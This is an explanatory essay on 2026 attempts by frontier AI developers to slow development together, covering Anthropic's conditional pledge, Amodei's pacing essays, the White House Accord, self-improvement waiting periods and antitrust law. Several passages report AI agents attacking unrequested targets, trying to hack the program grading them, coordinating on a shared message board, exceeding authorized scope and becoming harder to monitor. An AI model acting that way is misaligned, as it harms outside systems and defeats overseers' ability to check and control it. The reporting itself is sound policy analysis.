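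In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic went further than its safety framework, writing that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if there were systems for verifying a slowdown and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

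This condition is demanding and depends on verification systems that did not yet exist. Anthropic compared verification to monitoring the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and noted that such arrangements had taken decades to build. The phrase "we expect that we would" is also closer to a forecast than a promise.

Some observers doubted Anthropic's motive. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had filed confidential paperwork for a stock market listing only the week before, and that talk of dangerously powerful AI might raise investors' interest. The timing doesn't settle whether Anthropic was sincere, because a company can believe what it says and also benefit from saying it.

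Other chief executives have also favored limits that would apply to every leading developer. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a testing gate for frontier models, according to Tech Trenches. In their statement of 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that they gave no numeric threshold, timeline or enforcement body. Without a defined trigger, it is hard to tell when such a commitment would require a developer to stop.

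### A promise that may never come due

Under its June statement, Anthropic would not have to slow down if even one important rival refused to, and Tech Trenches expects that one always will. This is plausible, because if five developers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

Even if every developer promised to slow down if the others did, each could wait for the others to go first, and all of them could keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises. An assurance contract avoids this deadlock because a company can sign it while still racing.

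Still, a public statement of willingness can make such a contract easier to reach. A company considering proposing a slowdown has less reason to fear an embarrassing refusal from a rival that has already accepted the idea in principle. The rival would also find it harder to refuse. If OpenAI published a reasonable text with provisions for inspection, Anthropic's staff and critics could quote the June statement back at Anthropic. In a stag hunt, where each developer would rather slow down if it expected the others to, even a small increase in confidence that they will can matter.

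A promise to slow down is weak evidence that a company will do so, because a company that intends to race also benefits if its rivals believe it will slow down. In the five-developer example, a company that races gets a payoff of 3 if the other four slow down and 0 if they don't. Anthropic's insistence on verification helps because no developer would have to slow down based only on another's promise.

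Three months later, Amodei called for pacing, and leaders of several rival companies endorsed the call within hours. Earlier statements may have made them more receptive, but the July attack on Hugging Face could explain the change equally well. Anthropic's actions to make its condition achievable would be better evidence of its sincerity. In June it promised to research verification, bring policymakers and other AI companies together to discuss coordination, and publish the results. It could also sign a draft contract that specifies the trigger and the number of signatures required, and leave it open for rivals to sign.

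## The 2026 attempt to slow frontier development together

By early December 2026 the leading developers had not announced any contract to slow down. They had endorsed one another's statements, signed an accord with the White House and delayed some of their own work. The attack on Hugging Face in July did much to prompt these steps. Amodei cited the attack and recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that every frontier developer should act as if the incident had been its own.

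Employees had already asked their companies to prepare. The day after the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out, thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures from staff at frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Its central request, quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, is for government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which a company could agree to without slowing anything down.

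The letter started a debate about whether such preparation made sense. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi reports that many people became much more alarmed when they learned about the message board that OpenAI's models had shared before the attack.

### Amodei's first essay and the replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thought a pause made little sense when it was proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to show researchers how a dangerous AI might behave. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study these problems directly. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment.

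Amodei's plan has three steps. In the first, each developer accepts embedded evaluators, who could later verify any promise to slow down. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The slowdown would come from the second step, and Amodei wrote that parts of it are "legally challenging" without government support.

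Berkowitz recounts that three rivals replied that evening. Elon Musk, who had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said in an interview that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

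None of the three replies set any limits. They came 51 days before the midterm elections, while legislators were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep Congress in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that public restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. That would explain why the replies came so quickly, but they could still be sincere, and Altman at least gave something up with his decision on the stock market listing.

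OpenAI announced in September that it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without waiting for an antitrust exemption. The standards body the three companies are planning could help prepare for a joint slowdown, but it is not itself a slowdown.

### What the White House Accord commits the companies to

On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* gives its other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and lists the six: Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk. The text is a single page, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company agrees to four measures:

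1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release, and that keep them from hacking into outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and sees that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the outsiders.

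The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord at length. The accord opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the four measures that follow from it are all ones each company carries out internally. No company promises its rivals anything about how fast it will train models or when it will release them, so a signatory could adopt all four measures and still race its rivals.

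The third measure resembles Amodei's first step, and Amodei later wrote that the accord "advocated similar steps across the industry". But a yearly visit from an auditor would satisfy the accord, whereas an embedded evaluator has continuing access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common auditor or testing method. The six companies could therefore hire different auditors who apply different standards.

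The text contains no deadlines or penalties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump effectively acknowledged this when he said it binds the companies "morally". The signatories later met with administration officials and set a deadline of 31 December for the internal team and the auditor.

The companies' only joint commitment is to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". It is unclear whether the meeting with officials counts as one of these meetings, or whether the companies have held any others. For a joint slowdown, these meetings matter more than the four measures, because the six rivals could use them to agree on a common test or threshold.

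The accord has one strength that Amodei's plan lacked in September, the range of companies that accepted it. SpaceXAI, which received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index, promised the same kind of outside assessment as Anthropic did. The text also says "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law.

The law firm Crowell & Moring sees the accord as a move towards lighter regulation. In June, President Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release, but under the accord the companies do the checking. On 4 October, Trump announced an interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, which is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by around the start of February 2027.

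### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November Amodei proposed five elements for an American law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier development as a whole. He had previously asked companies to coordinate, and was now asking Congress to compel them. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterms had made safety legislation more likely.

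The speed limit is the most specific part of the proposal. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies use AI to write code that filters training data, which they have done for years and he considers unremarkable. At the other, a model builds its successor, and that successor builds the next, with no human involved. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period.

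Suppose Northfield finishes such a model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, its researchers must use the previous model for capability work until 30 April, and can study the new one in the meantime. If each model then helps to build a better one, Northfield can build at most about six successive models a year, however fast the AI works, or four with a 90-day wait.

The proposal depends heavily on how "significantly" is defined. A developer could improve its models in many small steps, none large enough to trigger the delay by itself. But if the rule covered every step, developers would have to run their research on models that were always two or three months old.

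Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule as an experiment. It exempts safety work, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's repost of a hostile article. This version would still allow up to 26 links a year, so for now the rule is partly practice. A company that tries it will learn which tasks count as capability research and whether its staff can work with an older model.

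UA.News reports that Amodei denied that any safety incident led Anthropic to postpone its pretraining run, and that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on security by January. Anthropic has moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, which makes their weights harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

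### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman published a memo a few hours after Amodei's essay. OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which can loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that a developer should show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each of a series of capability thresholds.

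Amodei also wants to block models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. By the end of November, the two companies therefore agreed on the basic idea of capability checkpoints but differed on who should run them. Amodei would give a government agency the power to stop a release or a training run. OpenAI wrote of common standards that developers set together, although it left society to decide how far AI should surpass people.

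OpenAI suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which it called its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity describes how well a language model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th word of a text before seeing it, and the text has *N* words, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

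A checkpoint needs a number that rivals can compare, and perplexity takes little compute to calculate. But the result changes with the text used and with how each company splits words into pieces, so developers would have to agree on both. Perplexity can also miss progress, because training a model to reason for longer or use tools can make it far more capable without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other tests, and has published figures showing its own progress over time, despite their commercial value. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces the idea to an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

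OpenAI wants monitorability to be the test for the first threshold, because its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the near term. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, he called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said its details would matter a lot.

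OpenAI also admitted in the memo that little had come of the autumn's cooperation. More than two months after announcing its work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it wrote that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

### Google's position

By contrast, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that day that advances in self-improvement had sped up the company's development of new models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He added that human oversight would remain essential.

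Kavukcuoglu had taken over from Hassabis in August, so Hassabis was the laboratory's chair and no longer ran it when he endorsed pacing in September. His support for pacing predates Amodei's essay. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported in July that he wanted an American-led standards body that could vet models before release and slow the whole industry if necessary. His model was FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers. Google could consistently want such a body and still compete hard until one existed, but its conduct in the autumn shows that Hassabis's endorsement did not slow its release schedule.

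### What slowed and what continued

Each delay in 2026 was a single company's decision. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, Axios reported, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost." It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

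| Company | What it held back | What it released from September to early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning in August; training and evaluation of its most capable models in September; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra; GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| Anthropic | Some riskier training in the summer; pretraining of its next model until January; use of new models in capability research for 14 days | Claude Opus 5.5; Claude Fable 5.2 |
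| Google | No announced safety delay | Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon |

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, nine days before Amodei's essay. Franzen (2026) took the title *'Welcome to the AGI era'* from Brockman's closing words at the press briefing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. Google released its last model of the autumn, Neon, on 18 November.

Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. By OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that it is the company's first public model with a "High" rating for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI.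 OpenAI released this model, which came closer to the danger Amodei had warned about, seven weeks after news broke that the company had shelved another over safety.

That sequence can also be read more favourably. OpenAI withheld a model that misbehaved, extended its monitoring, tightened its filters, and then released a successor. If the successor was safer, the delay did roughly what a safety delay is meant to do.

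Releases also reflect restraint only after a delay, because a model that comes out in November began training months before. If Anthropic's postponed run delays a release, customers will notice only in 2027. The autumn's releases do show that the September endorsements had no visible effect on models already in preparation. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* still called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, but less than three weeks without a newer one is no sign of a slowdown.

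### How much time the delays would buy

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, modeled its effect on AI progress. He estimated that postponing pretraining by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate.

Both men can be right, because Anthropic may lose much of its lead through the delay and the world may still gain almost no time. Gan's model gave a more hopeful result for a lab that slows down alone, but in that model the lab slows all its capability research for the whole takeoff, whereas Anthropic postponed one training run.

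Lifland's results for the waiting periods are better:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of wide distributions. The second row also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, assumptions that Lifland calls generous.

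Lifland supports a waiting period but wants a longer one, and he disagrees with Amodei about how long it will take to make AI safe. He expects that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that a slowdown would probably have to be international.

Amodei's own figures point to a similar problem. He hopes for an extra year or two, but he warned in September that companies in democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China's developers, which he puts at six to twelve months. Unless that lead grows, even a perfect agreement among American companies would barely reach the low end of what he wants. To extend the lead, he wants to tighten export controls on chips, and he supports three bills that would do so. The third step of his plan is international coordination.

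They disagree most sharply about a full pause. Amodei thinks one is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. The risk is that talks could easily outlast the American lead. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause by every relevant country, which would show how much of his objection is about China.

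The British government has started to prepare for such talks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a compact when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham conceded that the world can't wait for the summit, which would come too late on Amodei's timetable for a dangerous swarm.

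### Regulatory capture and rules without teeth

In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without the government, adding that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". Both companies have since delayed some work on their own, which partly meets his challenge, but the delays were short and both companies still want common rules.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, makes the charge more sharply in remarks that Freedom Bunker quotes. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never addresses how to align the officials who would control it, and that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

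Amodei briefly addresses the officials, saying that any regulator with the power to block a model should follow "a well-defined administrative process", so that it can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts this is possible, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle whether a model is safe enough. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which requires less judgement.

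The details of Amodei's plan also fit the capture theory badly. He wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and opposes any weakening of liability, whereas a company seeking protection from the law would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from lawsuits. A waiting period would most hurt developers whose newest models do most of their research, including Anthropic. The charge is stronger against audits and risk reports, because their cost is roughly fixed and so is a greater burden for a small company that reaches the frontier.

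thezvi has the opposite worry, that the rules would be too weak. He doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a determined company couldn't game. By his account, Anthropic already keeps one safety framework to satisfy a California law and a separate one that it actually follows. Asked why companies don't simply act responsibly by themselves, Amodei replies that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

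Outsiders also cannot confirm most of the delays. Tech Trenches made this complaint about Anthropic's postponed training run, and it applies equally to OpenAI's pause in September. Both companies point to embedded evaluators, whose access is still incomplete. OpenAI's perplexity figures could help a little if the company keeps publishing them, because a real pause in pretraining should appear as a flat stretch in the series. However, the figures would still come from OpenAI itself.

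## What antitrust law allows

Each delay in 2026 was one company's own decision, which antitrust law allows. A joint delay would be much riskier, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade", and an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly fits that description easily.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission can both bring civil cases under federal antitrust law, but only the Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. A sympathetic administration therefore can't guarantee that an agreement is safe from antitrust suits.

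Almost every commercial agreement restrains somebody's trade, so courts read the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. They use two main tests. Under the per se rule, courts condemn some agreements among competitors without weighing their benefits. The rule covers agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output that are "naked", meaning they aren't part of any wider collaboration. Under the rule of reason, a court weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Felstead notes that most antitrust cases fall under the rule of reason, but the law firm Holland & Knight thinks the choice between the two tests would decide whether an agreement to slow AI development is lawful.

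### What courts have made of good motives

The Supreme Court developed the rule of reason in *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918). A grain exchange had required members who bought grain on its way to Chicago after the day's session to pay the closing bid. This fixed a price overnight, but the Court upheld the rule because it affected a small part of the trade and drew more business into the open market. The case supports agreements on how developers compete, such as running the same test before release, much more than agreements on how fast they develop AI.

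In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), large oil companies had bought up surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep prices from falling. They argued that they were ending ruinous competition and that federal officials had known about the scheme. The Supreme Court held that price fixing is illegal per se. It added that tacit approval from officials gave no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could get immunity. By the same reasoning, the president's signature on the White House Accord wouldn't protect the six companies if they used their regular meetings to agree on a slowdown.

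*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) is the case that should worry developers most. The society's ethics code barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous structures. The Court refused to weigh this, because the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence that competition is itself harmful, and said that such arguments belong before Congress. Developers that said "racing makes AI dangerous, so we agreed not to race" would be making almost the same argument as the engineers. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably also stops the antitrust agencies from weighing gains in safety against lost competition.

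In *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* (1990), the Court also rejected the defence that a boycott served the public interest. Lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The fees were low, and better pay might have improved their clients' representation, but the Court still found the boycott illegal per se.

A narrower safety argument is still available under these cases. If customers want safe models but can't tell which ones are safe, common tests make competition work better, and a court can count that benefit. This argument supports agreements on testing and disclosure, but it is weaker for an agreement to slow development, because the main benefit of a slowdown is a lower risk of catastrophe for people who may not be customers.

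Courts also make an exception when a product couldn't exist without some restraints. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because a league has to agree on some rules. Developers might argue that safe superintelligence also requires some restraints. But they already sell frontier models without any agreement, so a judge may be hard to convince.

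### The carmakers and pollution controls

The closest American precedent for an agreement on the pace of technology is a case that never reached trial. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of conspiring since 1953 to restrain competition in pollution controls. The companies had shared their patents without royalties and, the government alleged, agreed to install new devices only on dates that suited all of them. The government also alleged that they had delayed nationwide installation of a device for controlling crankcase fumes until the 1963 models, although they could have installed it a year earlier.

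The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything. The settlement barred them from jointly holding back pollution controls, but it produced no ruling on the law. Still, the case shows that the government was willing to treat a shared timetable for technology as a restraint of trade, even without a price agreement. Sharing patents could have spread cleaner engines faster, so the case also shows how a cooperative scheme can go wrong.

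Developers would reply that they would be delaying a dangerous technology, whereas the carmakers delayed a safety technology. That difference might well persuade a prosecutor not to sue, but after *Professional Engineers* it may not help much in court.

### How exposed each kind of agreement is

No court has ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers. The ratings below apply the older cases and are rough.

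| Agreement | Legal risk | What lowers the risk | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing jailbreaks and attack methods | Low | Technical details only | Adding prices, customers or release dates |
| Reporting incidents and near-misses | Low | Reporting what happened, without product plans | Describing models that rivals haven't announced |
| Testing each other's models | Low for public models, higher for unreleased ones | Separate testing teams; each company decides alone what to do about the results | Letting the tester influence the release date |
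| Joint safety research | Low | A written contract and notice to the government | A ban on members' own research |
| Common safety standards | Moderate | Objective tests and an open process | Thresholds that only the largest companies can afford to meet |
| Windfall clause | Low if a charity receives the money | Each company signs separately with the charity | Payments to rivals |
| Pauses ordered by a shared auditor | Moderate to high | Fixed tests that leave the auditor no discretion | One company's failed test stops the others |
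| Stop-and-assist | High | Help limited to safety work | A promise to leave the market |
| Limits on training compute or release dates | Very high | A law that imposes the limit | A private agreement on pace alone |

Drafting matters most for the agreements in the middle of the table. Under the ancillary restraints doctrine, which Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* describes, a restraint that is part of a legitimate collaboration can escape the per se rule. Suppose Northfield and Calder set up a joint laboratory to test ways of containing a model, and agree not to train anything above a stated size for 90 days. If the laboratory needs the computing power this frees, the companies can argue that the project needs the limit. If the laboratory would work just as well without the limit, a court could consider the limit separately and condemn it as a naked restraint.

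The shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme raises a harder problem, because one developer's failed test can stop another's training. Felstead warns that this may work like a joint limit on output, even if each developer signs only with the auditor. An independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies at least an arguable case for the rule of reason. They could reduce the risk further if each developer paused only when its own model failed, but then an honest developer would again lose ground to the others.

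An assurance contract has the same conflict. Each company is reassured because its promise binds only if its rivals also sign, but those signatures would be strong evidence of an agreement.

Profit sharing between rivals conflicts with *Citizen Publishing* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that two Tucson newspapers had violated antitrust law by pooling their profits and fixing prices. In Bova and colleagues' model, sharing the prize makes the race safer because each company cares less about beating the other, but this weaker incentive to compete is also why antitrust law restricts profit pooling.

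Companies can also break the law while trying to pay for safety. In Felstead's example, two developers commit price fixing by agreeing on a minimum price for their most carefully aligned models so that neither has to cut its safety budget. If one developer agrees to serve businesses and the other consumers, they have divided the market.

Another problem is that the companies that write a standard can use it against rivals. *The “Safety” Cartel*, published by aicentral in a newsletter hostile to such cooperation, notes that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass. Publishing the test and letting smaller developers help design it would reduce this risk.

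### Parallel conduct and agreement

Section 1 applies only if there is an agreement. If Calder watches Northfield delay a model and then delays its own because the competitive pressure has eased, neither has broken the law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territory. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. Plaintiffs have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough.

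An agreement doesn't have to be written or secret. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter demanding restrictions on cheaper cinemas, and listed all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because each distributor knew that the plan needed the others to take part and went along with it. An essay in which one chief executive asks his rivals to slow down together, followed by their public approval, resembles that letter, except that there is no specific demand that the rivals then met.

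Courts often ask whether a company's decision made sense on its own. A developer that delays a model because it misbehaved in testing has an independent reason, but one that would have released the model if its rivals hadn't promised to wait does not. Before anyone at Northfield talks to Calder, Northfield's lawyers would therefore want its safety team to write down why it needs six more weeks.

An offer to collude can lead to enforcement even if nobody accepts it. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission took action against Valassis, an advertising company, after its chief executive used a call with stock analysts to signal terms for ending a price war. The Commission relied on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which private plaintiffs can't use. A statement such as "we will slow down if our competitors do" comes closer to such an offer than a general call for caution does, especially if it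 names dates or quantities.

### Joint requests to government

Companies face much less antitrust risk when they jointly ask the government to act. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would hurt the trucking industry. Under this rule, developers can jointly lobby Congress for a waiting period, draft the bill and testify for it, even if the bill would also help them commercially.

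Antitrust law protects companies that jointly ask the government to act, but the protection doesn't cover a private agreement to slow down while they wait for an answer. The lawyers in *Superior Court Trial Lawyers* wanted a new law on fees, but their boycott was illegal because they restrained trade to get it. An agreement among AI developers not to train larger models until Congress acts would have the same problem.

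Private standards bodies don't count as government either. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit. The Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability, although many local governments routinely copied the association's code into law. The same limit would apply to the standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning.

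### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers filed the first lawsuit over the slowdown on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that the four companies made a horizontal agreement, meaning one between direct competitors, to improve their products more slowly. They are seeking treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

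The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They argue that a slowdown makes those subscriptions less valuable, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, which is sensible because sincere concerns may be no defence under *Professional Engineers*.

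The plaintiffs rely on executives' statements and press reports, and their complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, following the Associated Press, reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began with a joint statement in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

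The plaintiffs also emphasize the request for a waiver, which they treat as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. They treat the decision to go ahead without waiting for one as proof of intent. Amodei wrote that the companies would need a waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

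This part of the case looks weak. A careful company would ask whether something is lawful. Altman's statement was about giving the public confidence in AI safety, which companies can work on without slowing down, and it does not commit OpenAI to a particular pace. Lehane did not mention SpaceXAI, and the public evidence against that company is largely Musk's comment that "Dario is right".

The September coverage describes only the filing of the complaint. The usual next step is a motion to dismiss, in which the companies would probably argue that nobody agreed to anything definite. Hassabis had said that the details still needed working through. The companies could also cite *Twombly* and argue that the attack on Hugging Face gave each of them its own reason to be careful. Asking the government for a waiver is petitioning, which antitrust law generally protects. Any company whose terms of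 service require individual arbitration may try to keep its customers out of the class action.

Public statements can still be enough to get a case past this stage. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington let passengers pursue a claim that four airlines had conspired to limit the number of seats, based partly on what executives had told investors about "capacity discipline". If the subscribers get that far, they can demand internal emails and learn what the companies discussed in private.

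The AI subscribers would find it harder to prove a loss. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports on a similar claim by Michigan, which accused four oil companies and a trade association of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. A federal court dismissed the case. It found most of the alleged harms too indirect and the state's theories of reduced variety and innovation too weakly supported in law. It accepted that energy overcharges could be an antitrust injury, but found their link to a conspiracy dating from 1979 too remote. The AI subscribers' claim is less remote, because they bought directly from the defendants and sued within days of the alleged agreement. But they would have to show how much better the models would have been without the agreement, which is harder because the companies kept releasing new models all autumn.

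Damages could still be large. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a jury finds that a year of slower progress made the service worth 5% less. The loss would be $600 million, which the court would triple to $1.8 billion. Each company that took part could be liable for the whole amount.

### Protection that Congress has already provided

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, is the best fit for joint safety research. It guarantees that a court will judge a research venture under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. Felstead thinks that joint work on red-teaming or robustness benchmarks would probably qualify. The guarantee applies only to making or performing a contract,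 so informal cooperation between researchers may fall outside it.

A slowdown probably also falls outside the Act, which excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and most agreements that restrict their other research. Felstead proposes an amendment that would let developers pause together in response to specific dangers, through a transparent, reviewable and time-limited process. This would help more with a pause after a failed test than with a general slowdown that has no end date and isn't tied to a particular model.

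The same Act protects standards organizations, but only those with open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal. A club of three developers wouldn't meet those conditions. Even if it did, the Act would protect the organization, not the companies taking part in it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 contains an antitrust exemption that lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A jailbreak that helps hackers could qualify, but evidence that a model deceives its testers probably wouldn't.

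Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act offer the broadest existing protection. The government has to find that national defence is threatened, and the attorney general has to conclude that no less anticompetitive arrangement would work. Officials then supervise the meetings, and companies that stay within the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used such an agreement to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic.

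The procedure exists mainly to increase production, and developers would be using it to hold something back. A willing government could argue that out-of-control cyberattacks threaten national defence. But Tom's Hardware reports that in September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", so it is hard to imagine his administration making the necessary finding.

### What the agencies can offer

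From 2000 to 2024, joint guidelines from the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice set out "safety zones", types of collaboration among competitors that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another covered research if at least three independent rival efforts remained. Neither would help frontier developers much. If four companies have equal shares, any two of them have 50% of the market, and a joint project between them leaves only two rivals.

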